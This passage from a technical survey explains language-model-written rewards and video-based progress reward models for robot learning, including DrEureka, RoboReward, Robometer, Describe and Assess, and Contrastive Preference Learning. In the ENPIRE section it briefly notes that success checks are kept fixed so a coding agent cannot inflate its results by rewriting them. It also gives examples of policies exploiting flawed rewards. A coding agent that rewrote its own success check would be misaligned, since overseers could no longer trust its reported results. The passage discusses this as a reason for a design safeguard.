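A policy can also score well in simulation by doing things that fail on a real robot, such as overexerting the motors. A search that ranks rewards by simulated performance may favour rewards without safety terms. An engineer could add penalties afterwards, but if they were too large, the robot might hardly move. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) instead told the language model from the start to include terms for stability, smooth movement and other desirable qualities, expecting it to balance these against the rest of the reward.

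The second problem is that simulated physics is never exactly right. Engineers often use *domain randomisation*, which varies quantities such as friction during training so that the policy can cope with errors in the simulator. The policy may fail on a real floor if the range of friction values is too narrow, but with too wide a range it may have to practise on surfaces where the task is impossible.

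DrEureka finds suitable ranges as follows:

1. It trains a policy with the safety-aware reward and the simulator's normal physics.
2. It changes one quantity at a time, trying values from very small to very large, and records which values the policy can handle.
3. It gives the lowest and highest of these values for each quantity to the language model, which decides what to vary and chooses ranges within those limits.
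4. It trains a new policy for each of the language model's proposals. The researchers then test all of these policies on the real robot, since policies trained under different physics are hard to compare in simulation.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents for physical tasks, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) collect the forward speeds of a real Go1, a small four-legged robot:

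| Training | Speed in metres per second |
|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, without safety instructions or randomisation | 0.0 |
| DrEureka's reward, without randomisation | 1.21 |
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 |
| DrEureka's reward and randomisation, best policy | 1.83 |

The first two rows both lack randomisation, so the difference between standing still and walking came from the reward. Randomisation then added another 0.62 metres per second, though part of that gain is due to the last row showing the best of several policies. Without the limits from step 2, 15 of 16 proposals led to jerky or unsafe movement.

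Across several real surfaces, DrEureka's policies were 34% faster than those from the human-designed setup and travelled 20% further. A robot hand using DrEureka's policy turned a cube nearly four times as often as it did with the human-developed policy. The researchers also used DrEureka to teach the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no earlier setup existed, and it stayed on for minutes at a time.

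### Letting a model watch the robot

The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, ranks rewards by how the robot behaves on video. A vision-language model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward code for each one. After training, it scores videos of each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score in writing. The method chooses the best reward by the average score instead of the task score, and uses the explanations to guide the next revision.

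In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target with both hands. An early policy delivered the package every time, but by leaning the humanoid's body against it. GPT-5 identified this from the video and scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5.

The early code averaged the contact scores of the two hands and rewarded moving the box separately. Scores of 0.9 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right would average 0.5. The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the box by the smaller score, 0.1 in this example, so a robot that pushes with only one hand, or with its torso, earns very little for moving the box.

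Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. *Alignment* here means how closely the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Method | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Experts' dense rewards | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

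Video analysis made the biggest difference on the humanoid tasks, where Eureka succeeded slightly more often but sometimes did so by throwing the package to the target. In a further test on the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Also splitting the task into subtasks raised success from 0.83 to 1.0 but had little effect on alignment.

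Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, measured alignment by rating videos on a five-point scale. The Reward Design Agent had selected its rewards using similar judgements, so any mistakes that both models share would inflate its alignment score. Human ratings would be stronger evidence. The success rates don't have this problem, because each benchmark calculates success from the simulation's state.

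### Long tasks

Rewards for early subtasks can also interfere with later ones. In the humanoid basketball task, the reward that the Reward Design Agent wrote for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) introduces L2HR, in which a language model writes rewards for two levels of policy. The high-level policy chooses the next subtask, and the low-level policy carries it out. "Put the cup down before you close the laptop" could shape the high-level reward, while "go slowly near the laptop" could shape the low-level one. Because subtasks take different amounts of time, the high-level problem is a *semi-Markov decision process*, a version of reinforcement learning in which one action can last many steps. An earlier method also generated rewards for a hierarchy, but only for completing the task. L2HR also covers people's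 preferences about how the robot behaves.

In Li and colleagues' CurricuLLM, a language model writes an ordered list of subtasks and reward code for each, so that the robot can learn a difficult skill in stages. On a simulated humanoid that had to move at a requested velocity, CurricuLLM's average error was 0.46 metres per second, compared with 0.41 for a human-designed reward and 1.13 for a single reward that the language model wrote without revision.

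### The cost of testing each reward

All these searches must train a policy for every candidate reward. Using fewer candidates saves computing time but gives worse results. In the test with the package and the charger, the Reward Design Agent succeeded 20% of the time with one candidate per round, 51% with two and 100% with eight.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use AI agents, describes some ways to check rewards with less computation. EvoNav, a method for navigation, filters reward programs with simple rules and short training runs. This works only if the rewards that look best early on are also best after full training. CRWM instead learns from existing data how changes to a reward affect behaviour, then has a language model write the reward in one attempt. It doesn't test that reward by training a policy, so it can't correct mistakes.

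### Building the checks once

On a physical robot, somebody also has to put the objects back after every attempt and decide whether the attempt succeeded. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people first help coding agents automate both jobs, and the agents can then run experiments without supervision.

To build the success check, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. A coding agent then writes a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a zip tie, the program uses two camera views to check that the strap passes through the head, and responds in under 150 milliseconds. For inserting a pin, it combines measurements of how well the pin lines up with the hole, how deep the pin is and how much force is on the gripper.

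This is reward code too, but unlike Eureka's, it is sparse and stays fixed. A sparse reward is workable here partly because the automatic reset can put the robot just before the hardest part of the task. Because the reward stays fixed while the agents change the training code, choose learning algorithms or write control programs, an agent can't improve its results by rewriting the check. Qin and colleagues recommend more generally that the measurements used to judge an agent stay the same, whatever else it is allowed to change.

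The agents reached a 99% success rate on real tasks that included pushing a T-shaped block into place, organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. The robot was allowed eight tries per attempt, so this doesn't mean that it almost always succeeds on the first try. The tries are not independent, because the robot continues after seeing its own failure, but if they were, a policy that succeeded on 44% of tries would reach 99% in eight. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill.

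Using eight robots instead of one reduced the time needed for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Language-model use rose faster than the number of robots. Real conditions were also much harder than simulated ones. With hand-coded control strategies, all three coding agents solved the block task in simulation, but only one solved it on a real robot.

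### Showing the motion as well as scoring it

Rewarding a robot directly for "walk happily" would require a formula for happiness. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboForge, a system that instead gives the robot an example motion to follow. GPT-6 Astra writes a program that generates the motion, checks it against the robot's joint limits and rewards a policy for tracking it. After observing the trained policy, the model can revise the motion, the reward or both.

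The researchers compared RoboForge with two other methods on 19 tasks with four simulated robots. All three methods used GPT-6 Astra. One of the other methods generated a motion the same way RoboForge does but never revised it after training. The other was a Eureka-style search that could revise only the reward. Fifty-seven people rated the videos from 1 to 5. RoboForge averaged 3.97, the unrevised motions 3.60 and the Eureka-style search 2.10.

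The low score for Eureka-style search is weak evidence about the original method, because this version tested only two rewards in each of two rounds. It trained four policies per task, compared with 40 per search in the matched comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* and up to 400 in Eureka's own experiments. The researchers chose this number so that both methods could use the same total amount of training. Their result therefore suggests that when only a few training runs are possible, an example motion is more useful than another attempt at the reward.

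In another test, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the training tools without telling it how to use them. It created a reference motion in 16 of the 19 tasks, and its policies received an average rating of 3.61.

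## Training general models that score robot video

Xiao and colleagues' coding agents had to write a new success check for every task. A general reward model would make that unnecessary. It takes a video of a robot and a sentence naming the task, and scores how well the robot is doing, ideally even for tasks and robots that were not in its training data.

The main argument for models that score video is that reward code needs measured quantities, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop, and real robots have cameras but no simulator state to read them from. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that rewards based on such measurements suit simulators and specially instrumented rooms but not open-ended real settings.

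The other argument for general models is that they save human effort. Preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning usually need new comparisons or demonstrations for each task. A general model needs a lot of data once, but after that a person only has to name the task.

Most of these models give a *progress reward*, a dense reward that scores how much of the task the robot has completed. In the cup task, the score might rise to 0.3 when the arm grasps the cup and to 0.7 when the cup is most of the way across the desk, then fall to 0.1 if the arm drops it. Some robot policies contain a value function that estimates much the same thing, but here the scorer is a separate model.

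### From matching captions to predicting progress

The simplest general scorers need no robot data. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption, can compare each camera frame with a description such as "a cup at the far end of the desk", and the robot's reward rises as the match improves. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough prior that often needs rescaling or a threshold before it can serve as a reward. CLIP also scores each frame without its history, so two moments that look alike get the same score even if they come from different stages of the task.

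RL-VLM-F (2024) replaces the person who answers preference questions with a vision-language model (VLM). The VLM compares two images of the robot and chooses the better one for the task. A reward model then learns from these choices. This saves the person's time, but every task still needs its own reward model, and that model also learns the VLM's mistakes.

Progress labels can instead come from each frame's position in the video. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. These labels require no manual annotation, but they never decrease during a demonstration, so a network trained on them could do well by just estimating how much time has passed. ReWiND (2025) addresses this by playing part of a demonstration backwards. If the cup demonstration has ten frames, showing frames 1 to 7 followed by 6, 5 and 4 gives labels that rise to 0.7 and then fall to 0.4, as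 if the arm had carried the cup most of the way and then taken it back.

Rewinding successful demonstrations gives a model some examples of failure, but unusual ones. Robots sometimes carry objects back to where they started, but more often they drop them or close the gripper on empty air, and reversing a successful demonstration doesn't show either of these failures.

### How RoboReward makes failures out of successes

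Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage of failures in *RoboReward*, because the largest public collection of robot videos consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations. They kept the videos unchanged and changed the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove becomes a partial success if the instruction is "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot at least moved the pepper. If the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove", the same video is a complete failure. Language models wrote these alternative instructions from a detailed description of the video, and a VLM removed the ones that didn't fit.

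The researchers also cut successful videos short, which leaves the original task unfinished. Finally, they added recordings, many of them natural failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people had scored real policies. This gave 45,072 training examples, each with a score from 1 to 5 for the final state. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met.

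The researchers chose a five-level progress scale after an experiment on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a VLM to predict success or failure, a continuous progress score, or progress in five levels, and then used its predictions as rewards to train policies. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the true reward, while predicted success worked much worse. This is probably because an error of one level does little harm, whereas wrongly predicting success rewards a failed attempt. They preferred five levels to continuous scores because people can assign them more consistently.

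In the same simulations, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy success. That is a good reason to test reward models on recorded videos, which takes far less effort than training a robot with each one. But most of the reward models compared were the same network saved at different points in its training. Policy success could differ more between two unrelated models with the same average error, for example if a policy can exploit the mistakes of one but not the other.

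Lee and colleagues then tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 episodes whose labels a person had checked. The error is the average difference, in levels, between the model's score and the correct score. The last two rows come from a separate test of what the training data contributed.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 |
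| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters, before RoboReward training | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without shortened videos | 1.08 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.45 |

Training without the artificial failures made the model considerably worse than it was before training. It still did well on RoboArena videos, where it had seen real failures, so it had probably learned to give high scores to everything else. Accuracy also varied widely between robots. The larger RoboReward model was the most accurate on average, but it was off by 1.39 levels on one set of videos of a two-armed robot.

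To test the rewards on a real arm, the researchers started from a policy that could already do a little and used reinforcement learning to steer it. These are success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

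Neither task had appeared in RoboReward's training. Its rewards achieved much of what a person's judgement could, more so on the drawer task than on the monkey task.

### How Robometer uses failed attempts

Failed attempts are hard to score for progress at every moment. Suppose a robot arm that should deliver a cup lifts it, moves it around and puts it down halfway. People may disagree about whether that deserves 0.3 or 0.6, but they will agree that it is worse than delivering the cup. *Robometer* learns from comparisons like this, so it can use failures that nobody has scored. Its training data contains over a million videos of people and 21 types of robot.

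The model is a VLM with 4 billion parameters and three extra outputs. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

Loss = progress loss + preference loss + success loss

The progress output estimates how far the task has come at each frame. Its labels come from the clock, as in ReWiND. The success output says whether the task is finished. For the preference output, the model sees two videos and an instruction and predicts which video carries the instruction out better. The pairs come from three sources:

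- two attempts at the same task, one of which got further than the other
- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a demonstration and a rewound version of it

People don't have to compare the videos. The program also reduces both videos to eight frames so that the model can't use length to guess which is better.

The preference loss differs from the Bradley–Terry loss in one respect. It does not compare two rewards. The network looks at both videos together and outputs a probability directly, so the comparisons can improve the progress scores only because both outputs share most of the same network. They improved them a good deal, as this test on scenes that were not in the training data shows:

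| Training | Frame order in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, 0.31 means that 66% of pairs are in the right order, 0.54 means 77% and 0.64 means 82%. The first column, the correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, hardly changes, so a model can track progress through a successful video almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising a failure.

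Robometer had a ranking score of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so more of its lead came from the larger data set than from the new loss functions.

Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a VLM both score and compare the same videos. In about 20% of the training pairs, the video with the higher score lost the direct comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so the researchers kept those and changed the scores as little as possible to fit. Suppose four attempts, ordered from worst to best by comparison, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, 2.5, which rounds up to 3. Christiano and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who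 compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

On a real arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. With RoboReward's rewards, the success rate reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance could account for the difference between 17 successes and 11. The difference was clearer on a second, two-stage task, where the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. Both tests used the smaller RoboReward model, which was less accurate than the larger one on RoboReward's own benchmark, and they used it both to reward attempts and to decide when they were over.

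A general model can also be the starting point for a specialised one. Further training on 11,000 videos of robot failures and corrections raised Robometer's ranking score on such videos from 0.44 to 0.80. The original VLM reached only 0.10 with the same training.

### Scoring video with prompts alone

Some researchers think VLMs can already interpret robot video well enough, and that the difficulty is in extracting accurate progress scores from them. An early method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a video before prompting the VLM to score the progress in each one, so that the VLM can't simply give each frame a higher score than the last. This works moderately well with large commercial models but poorly with small open ones.

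Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that small VLMs understand the video but are bad at writing numbers. Their prompt says that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward is

R = log P("True")

where P is the probability the VLM assigns to "True" as its next word. If that probability rises from 1% to 50% as the arm carries the cup across the desk, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. The VLM doesn't have to produce a number, and nobody has to train it.

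The researchers used the rewards to give more weight to useful moments in demonstrations. On six real tasks, this raised the total score from about 29 to 41 out of 60, compared with ordinary imitation of the same data. They also found TOPReward to be as good as Robometer or better at judging video, but two other teams found the opposite:

| Test | What it measures | TOPReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
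| TOPReward's own benchmark | Frame order in successful videos | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Public robot demonstrations | Frame order in successful videos | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Robometer's unseen scenes | Frame order in successful videos | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Robometer's unseen scenes | Ranking of attempts | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Describe and Assess benchmark | Ranking of attempts | 0.24 | 0.56 |

All of these tests used TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen VLM, and Dieter Fox is an author of all three papers, so neither VLM size nor rivalry between laboratories explains the disagreement. The wording and format of the prompt may partly explain it. Chen and colleagues report that the method works much worse if the prompt follows the usual chat format, and they advise checking the prompt for each VLM. A reward this sensitive to formatting is risky to use on a new robot without testing it first.

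In *D&A* ("Describe and Assess"), Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures of such prompts to *confirmation bias*, the tendency of a VLM that has read the instruction to judge that the robot is following it. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, which rewards any movement.

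Their method keeps the instruction away from the part of the process that watches the video:

1. A VLM lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. It sees the instruction, so that it can name objects in enough detail.
2. A second call describes what the robot does at each moment, using that list but not the instruction.
3. A third call reads the instruction and the description. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each moment against that.

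The list of objects was essential. On Robometer's unseen scenes, a plain prompt had a ranking score of 0.49, and asking for a success criterion raised it to 0.56. Adding the blind description without the list lowered the score to 0.46, because the description often left out or failed to identify the object that mattered. With all three steps, the score was 0.63, about the same as Robometer's.

That test used a fairly cheap VLM. The score was 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra, both above Robometer's 0.64. The version with GPT-6 Astra also beat the trained models on RoboReward's benchmark and on a new one that Memmel and colleagues collected. The results on the two older benchmarks are stronger evidence, because the makers of competing models designed those benchmarks. By November 2026, a leading general model with a careful prompt could judge robot video better than small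 models trained for the purpose. A specialised model built on a stronger VLM might regain the lead, but its makers would have to repeat the training each time a better VLM came out.

The method also worked on real robots. A policy asked to put the fruit, a banana, in a bowl kept grasping a toy ice cream cone instead and succeeded 10% of the time. About 90 minutes of reinforcement learning with the new rewards raised the success rate to 100%. With TOPReward's rewards, the success rate was 5%, because those rewards were high for both the cone and the banana.

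This method is slow and expensive because each score takes several calls to a large model. The describer needs the whole video, so rewards are available only after an attempt ends. If the model is commercial, its provider may also change it. Finally, the assessor has only the description to work from. "The arm carries the cup past the laptop" doesn't give the distance between them, which could be two centimetres or twenty.

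### Teaching a robot from scratch

In the real-robot tests above, reinforcement learning started from a policy that could already do part of the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the robot starts with random movements and learns from the model's rewards alone, without demonstrations or success labels.

SOLE-R1 reasons in words before giving each score. It describes what has changed since the last moment, whether the change helped, and what remains. For training, the researchers made realistic failures in a simulator by inserting random actions into good demonstrations, sometimes letting the robot recover. They calculated progress from the gripper's distance to the object and the object's distance to the goal. For real videos, they used elapsed time and rewound footage instead.

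Across 40 tasks, almost all simulated, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 when trained with SOLE-R1, seven with GPT-5 as the judge, and five with Gemini 3 Pro. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no success outside one simulator, where they exceeded 40% success on four tasks. Robometer's rewards could therefore improve a real arm that already succeeded one time in five, but mostly could not teach a robot that had never succeeded.

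Without the written reasoning, the scores were flatter and missed small but important changes. Policies more often learned to exploit the judge when the researchers trained it only on expert demonstrations and rewound versions of them. This agrees with the RoboReward and Robometer experiments, in which failures in the training data also made a large difference.

Schroeder and colleagues reward the robot at every step with its current progress. As in the grid world, these rewards add up over time, so an arm that holds the cup just short of its destination, at a progress of 0.9, collects 18 over 20 steps. It would have collected far less if it had delivered the cup straight away and the attempt had ended there. The alternative is to reward the change in progress. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so the robot earns nothing by hovering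 or by going round in circles like the 1998 bicycle. Schroeder and colleagues tried a reward of this kind but found the simpler one sufficient. Memmel and colleagues used the change in progress when learning from recorded attempts.

### Following mistakes and recoveries

Robots often make mistakes and recover during real attempts at a task, but the usual test of a progress model assumes steady progress. It checks whether scores rise with time, so it penalises a model that correctly lowers its score when the robot drops something. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark to address this, with 3,156 recorded attempts by one type of robot at two jobs, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each attempt and every frame that belonged to a mistake, such as a drop or an empty grasp.

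The correct score rises steadily within each stage and falls during a mistake, at most as fast as it had been rising. If progress had been growing by 0.2 percentage points per frame, a mistake lasting 50 frames would lower it by at most 10 points. This rule is a convention and doesn't measure how much progress the robot lost. For example, the score falls gradually when the robot drops a bottle, even though the drop may undo all its progress at once.

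The benchmark's makers also built REMORA, a model that keeps a memory of earlier frames. It needs this memory because a bottle can look much the same before and after scanning. When the stage is unclear, a model might give equal probability to 30% and 70% progress. Averaging these gives 50%, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA instead chooses the likely value closest to its previous estimate. For the bottles, its average error was 3.3 percentage points with this rule and 6.0 without it.

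An earlier model called SARM, trained on the same scores, had an error of 3.5 points. SARM's estimates fluctuated more from frame to frame but ordered the moments slightly more accurately. On this evidence, REMORA's main advantage is that its estimates are smoother.

Wang and colleagues compared only these two models, both trained for the specific tasks, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how well general models track setbacks. Every attempt also ends in success, and only one of the 196 parcel test attempts contains any mistakes. The bottle test is more useful because 25 of its 120 attempts contain mistakes.

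### What progress scores leave out

RoboReward's scale is based only on the final state, so it can't distinguish path A from path B, just as a score for delivery alone can't. Labels based on elapsed time can't distinguish them either, because the score rises from 0 to 1 on both paths, whether the trip takes three seconds or six and wherever the laptop is.

People can express this kind of preference by comparing clips, but Robometer's pairs always differ in how far the robot got, in the task, or in whether part of the video runs backwards. Two complete deliveries are never paired, so the model learns to rank finished tasks above unfinished ones but doesn't learn which of two finished tasks a person would like better.

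According to *Robometer*, a camera also can't directly measure some things that matter, such as contact forces and the firmness of a grasp. An arm that squeezes a paper cup too hard may therefore look fine until the cup collapses. The Robometer model isn't trained to recognise dangerous states either. The paper suggests adding a separate output for safety, which would need its own labels.

A user could add the missing condition to the instruction: "Move the cup across the desk without going near the laptop." Describe and Assess could turn this into a success criterion, though its descriptions are unreliable about exact distances. The user would still have to think of the laptop beforehand. They could instead keep the progress score and subtract a penalty for time the robot spends near the laptop, but they would have to choose the penalty's weight.

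## Training the robot without a separate reward model

Most of the methods so far have two stages. They fit a reward to what people did or said, then train a policy to maximise it. The fitted reward can be wrong if people don't choose the way the method assumes, and the policy may then learn to exploit the reward's errors. Slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R note that general reward models could work, "but RL will exploit weaknesses if they exist".

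Some researchers therefore train the policy directly on the human data. One version starts from a different assumption about what people judge when they compare two clips.

### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

Suppose someone watches two one-second clips in which the arm stays far from the laptop. The cup moves a second closer to its destination in the first clip and a second further away in the second. Both clips receive the same penalty for one second of delay, so their total rewards are equal. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that people will choose between them at random, but nearly everyone would choose the first.

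Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare the *regret* of the two clips:

regret = V(first state) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state))

V is the highest total reward the robot could still earn from a state. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise. With a weight of 1 on travel time, the first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 2, because the arm has wasted a second and needs another to get back. Putting this difference into the same logistic function gives an 88% chance of choosing the first clip.

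For two complete trips from the same starting point, such as paths A and B, the total-reward and regret accounts predict the same choice. They differ when a clip leaves out what happens next. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. A second clip shows another car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape is the only damage shown in either, but the second has the lower regret.

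If luck affects the outcome, the full version of the model uses the expected result of each action. It therefore predicts that people will prefer a sensible decision to buying a lottery ticket, even if the ticket wins. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder if they don't know what the robot can do.

### The evidence from people

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts with online workers and a simulated delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed that by a dollar. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

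The average loss on unseen answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better than total reward, but neither predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. This is clearer evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clip.

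The researchers also used the answers to learn reward functions, and computed the best policy for each. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model did. With 180 or more, both models always led to one. To do this, the total-reward model needed a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

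The experiment used a grid world with a known reward and a map that participants could see, and it did not involve a robot. Judging the best available movement of a seven-jointed arm from a short video is probably harder.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

A practical drawback of the regret model is that V depends on the reward the program is trying to learn, so every change to the reward changes the regret of every clip. Knox and colleagues used an approximation. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) leaves out both V and the reward.

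Their derivation uses the *advantage* of an action, which is the return from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards, minus the return from behaving as well as possible from the start. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Hejna and colleagues assume that the best policy maximises reward plus α times its entropy, a bonus for not always choosing the same action. For such a policy,

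π(action | state) = exp(advantage / α)

and therefore

advantage = α log π(action | state)

The advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives to the action. Substituting this into the regret model gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(α Σ γᵗ log π(actions in clip 1) − α Σ γᵗ log π(actions in clip 2))

where σ is the logistic function and each sum runs over the steps of a clip. The only unknown is the policy. Training minimises −log P for the clips people preferred, which is ordinary supervised learning.

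In the cup example, suppose the arm chooses once between path A and path B, and people prefer A 73% of the time. With α at 1, the fitted policy also takes path A 73% of the time. With α at 0.1, it takes path A more than 99.99% of the time, because the difference in log-probability between the paths must be ten times as large to fit the same preference.

Hejna and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With limited data, however, a policy that gives path A a probability of 0.73% and path B 0.27% fits the answers as well as one that gives them 73% and 27%. The remaining 99% could go to an action that nobody has compared, such as throwing the cup. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number below 1. If that number is 0.5 and α is 1, an answer of A adds 0.54 to the loss for the policy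 with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and 2.09 for the one that might throw the cup.

People may judge by regret while the software models them as adding up rewards. The software then fits an estimate of the advantage instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. They need not be serious, since Hejna and colleagues proved that using the true advantage as a reward leads to the same best policy. However, reinforcement learning is then redundant, because the best action in any state is already the one with the highest advantage.

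### How well it works

Hejna and colleagues tested the direct method on six simulated manipulation tasks, using recorded attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time. When the policy received the simulator's measurements and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the direct method beat a standard two-stage method on five tasks. The two performed about equally when the policy received camera images instead. The direct method trained one network with 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while the two-stage method trained four networks with 9.6 million parameters in 16.5 hours.

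The simulated raters in these tests answered according to regret, as the method assumes. Results with real people's answers were mixed. These are scores on two simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 human preferences for each "expert" data set and 500 for each "replay" data set:

| Data set | Contrastive Preference Learning | Two-stage method | Two-stage method with a transformer reward model |
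|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 109 | 100 | 110 |
| Walker, replay | 48 | 72 | 77 |
| Hopper, expert | 109 | 89 | 87 |
| Hopper, replay | 72 | 60 | 79 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker result was poor because one person had labelled the data by following fixed rules, which may not resemble regret. They also had too few human answers to train the policy on those alone, so they first trained a separate model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This model judges whole clips instead of single steps, so it isn't a reward model, but its errors can still reach the policy.

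### GRAPE and the source of the preferences

*Vision-language-action models* are large policies that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually train them to imitate successful demonstrations, so they learn little about failure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, trained one on pairs of better and worse attempts, adapting a method for language models called Direct Preference Optimization:

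Loss = −log σ(β [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

π is the probability that the policy gives to all the actions in an attempt, and π₀ is the same probability under the policy before this training. The loss falls as the better attempt becomes more likely, relative to π₀, than the worse one. The formula comes from assuming that the policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from π₀. Under that assumption, an attempt's reward is β log(π/π₀) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when both attempts start from the same state.

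Zhang and colleagues considered human rankings too expensive, so a program ranks the attempts by a score:

Score = λ₁ log π(attempt) + λ₂ exp(−total cost) + λ₃ (1 if successful, otherwise 0)

In GRAPE, a language model writes the functions that calculate penalties for each stage, such as for a collision. GRAPE therefore has no learned reward model, but it depends on reward code to decide which attempts are better.

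On a real robot, GRAPE succeeded in 50% of attempts across all test categories, compared with 32% for the same model trained only by imitation. The score contributed to such gains. In simulation, training with the full score led to 43% success, while training on random successes paired with random failures led to 35%.

The researchers also changed the cost thresholds to emphasise different goals on the real robot:

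| Training | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53% | 142 | 35% |
| GRAPE, emphasis on safety | 30% | 146 | 54% |
| GRAPE, emphasis on efficiency | 58% | 126 | 52% |
| GRAPE, emphasis on completing the task | 39% | 132 | 58% |

Emphasising efficiency produced the fastest robot and the most collisions. Somebody still has to choose the trade-off, as with the cup.

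### How π\*0.6 learns from practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses success and speed instead of preferences. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model that improves by practising on real robots:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert can also take over to correct mistakes.
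2. A separate network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. It gives a very low value when it expects failure.
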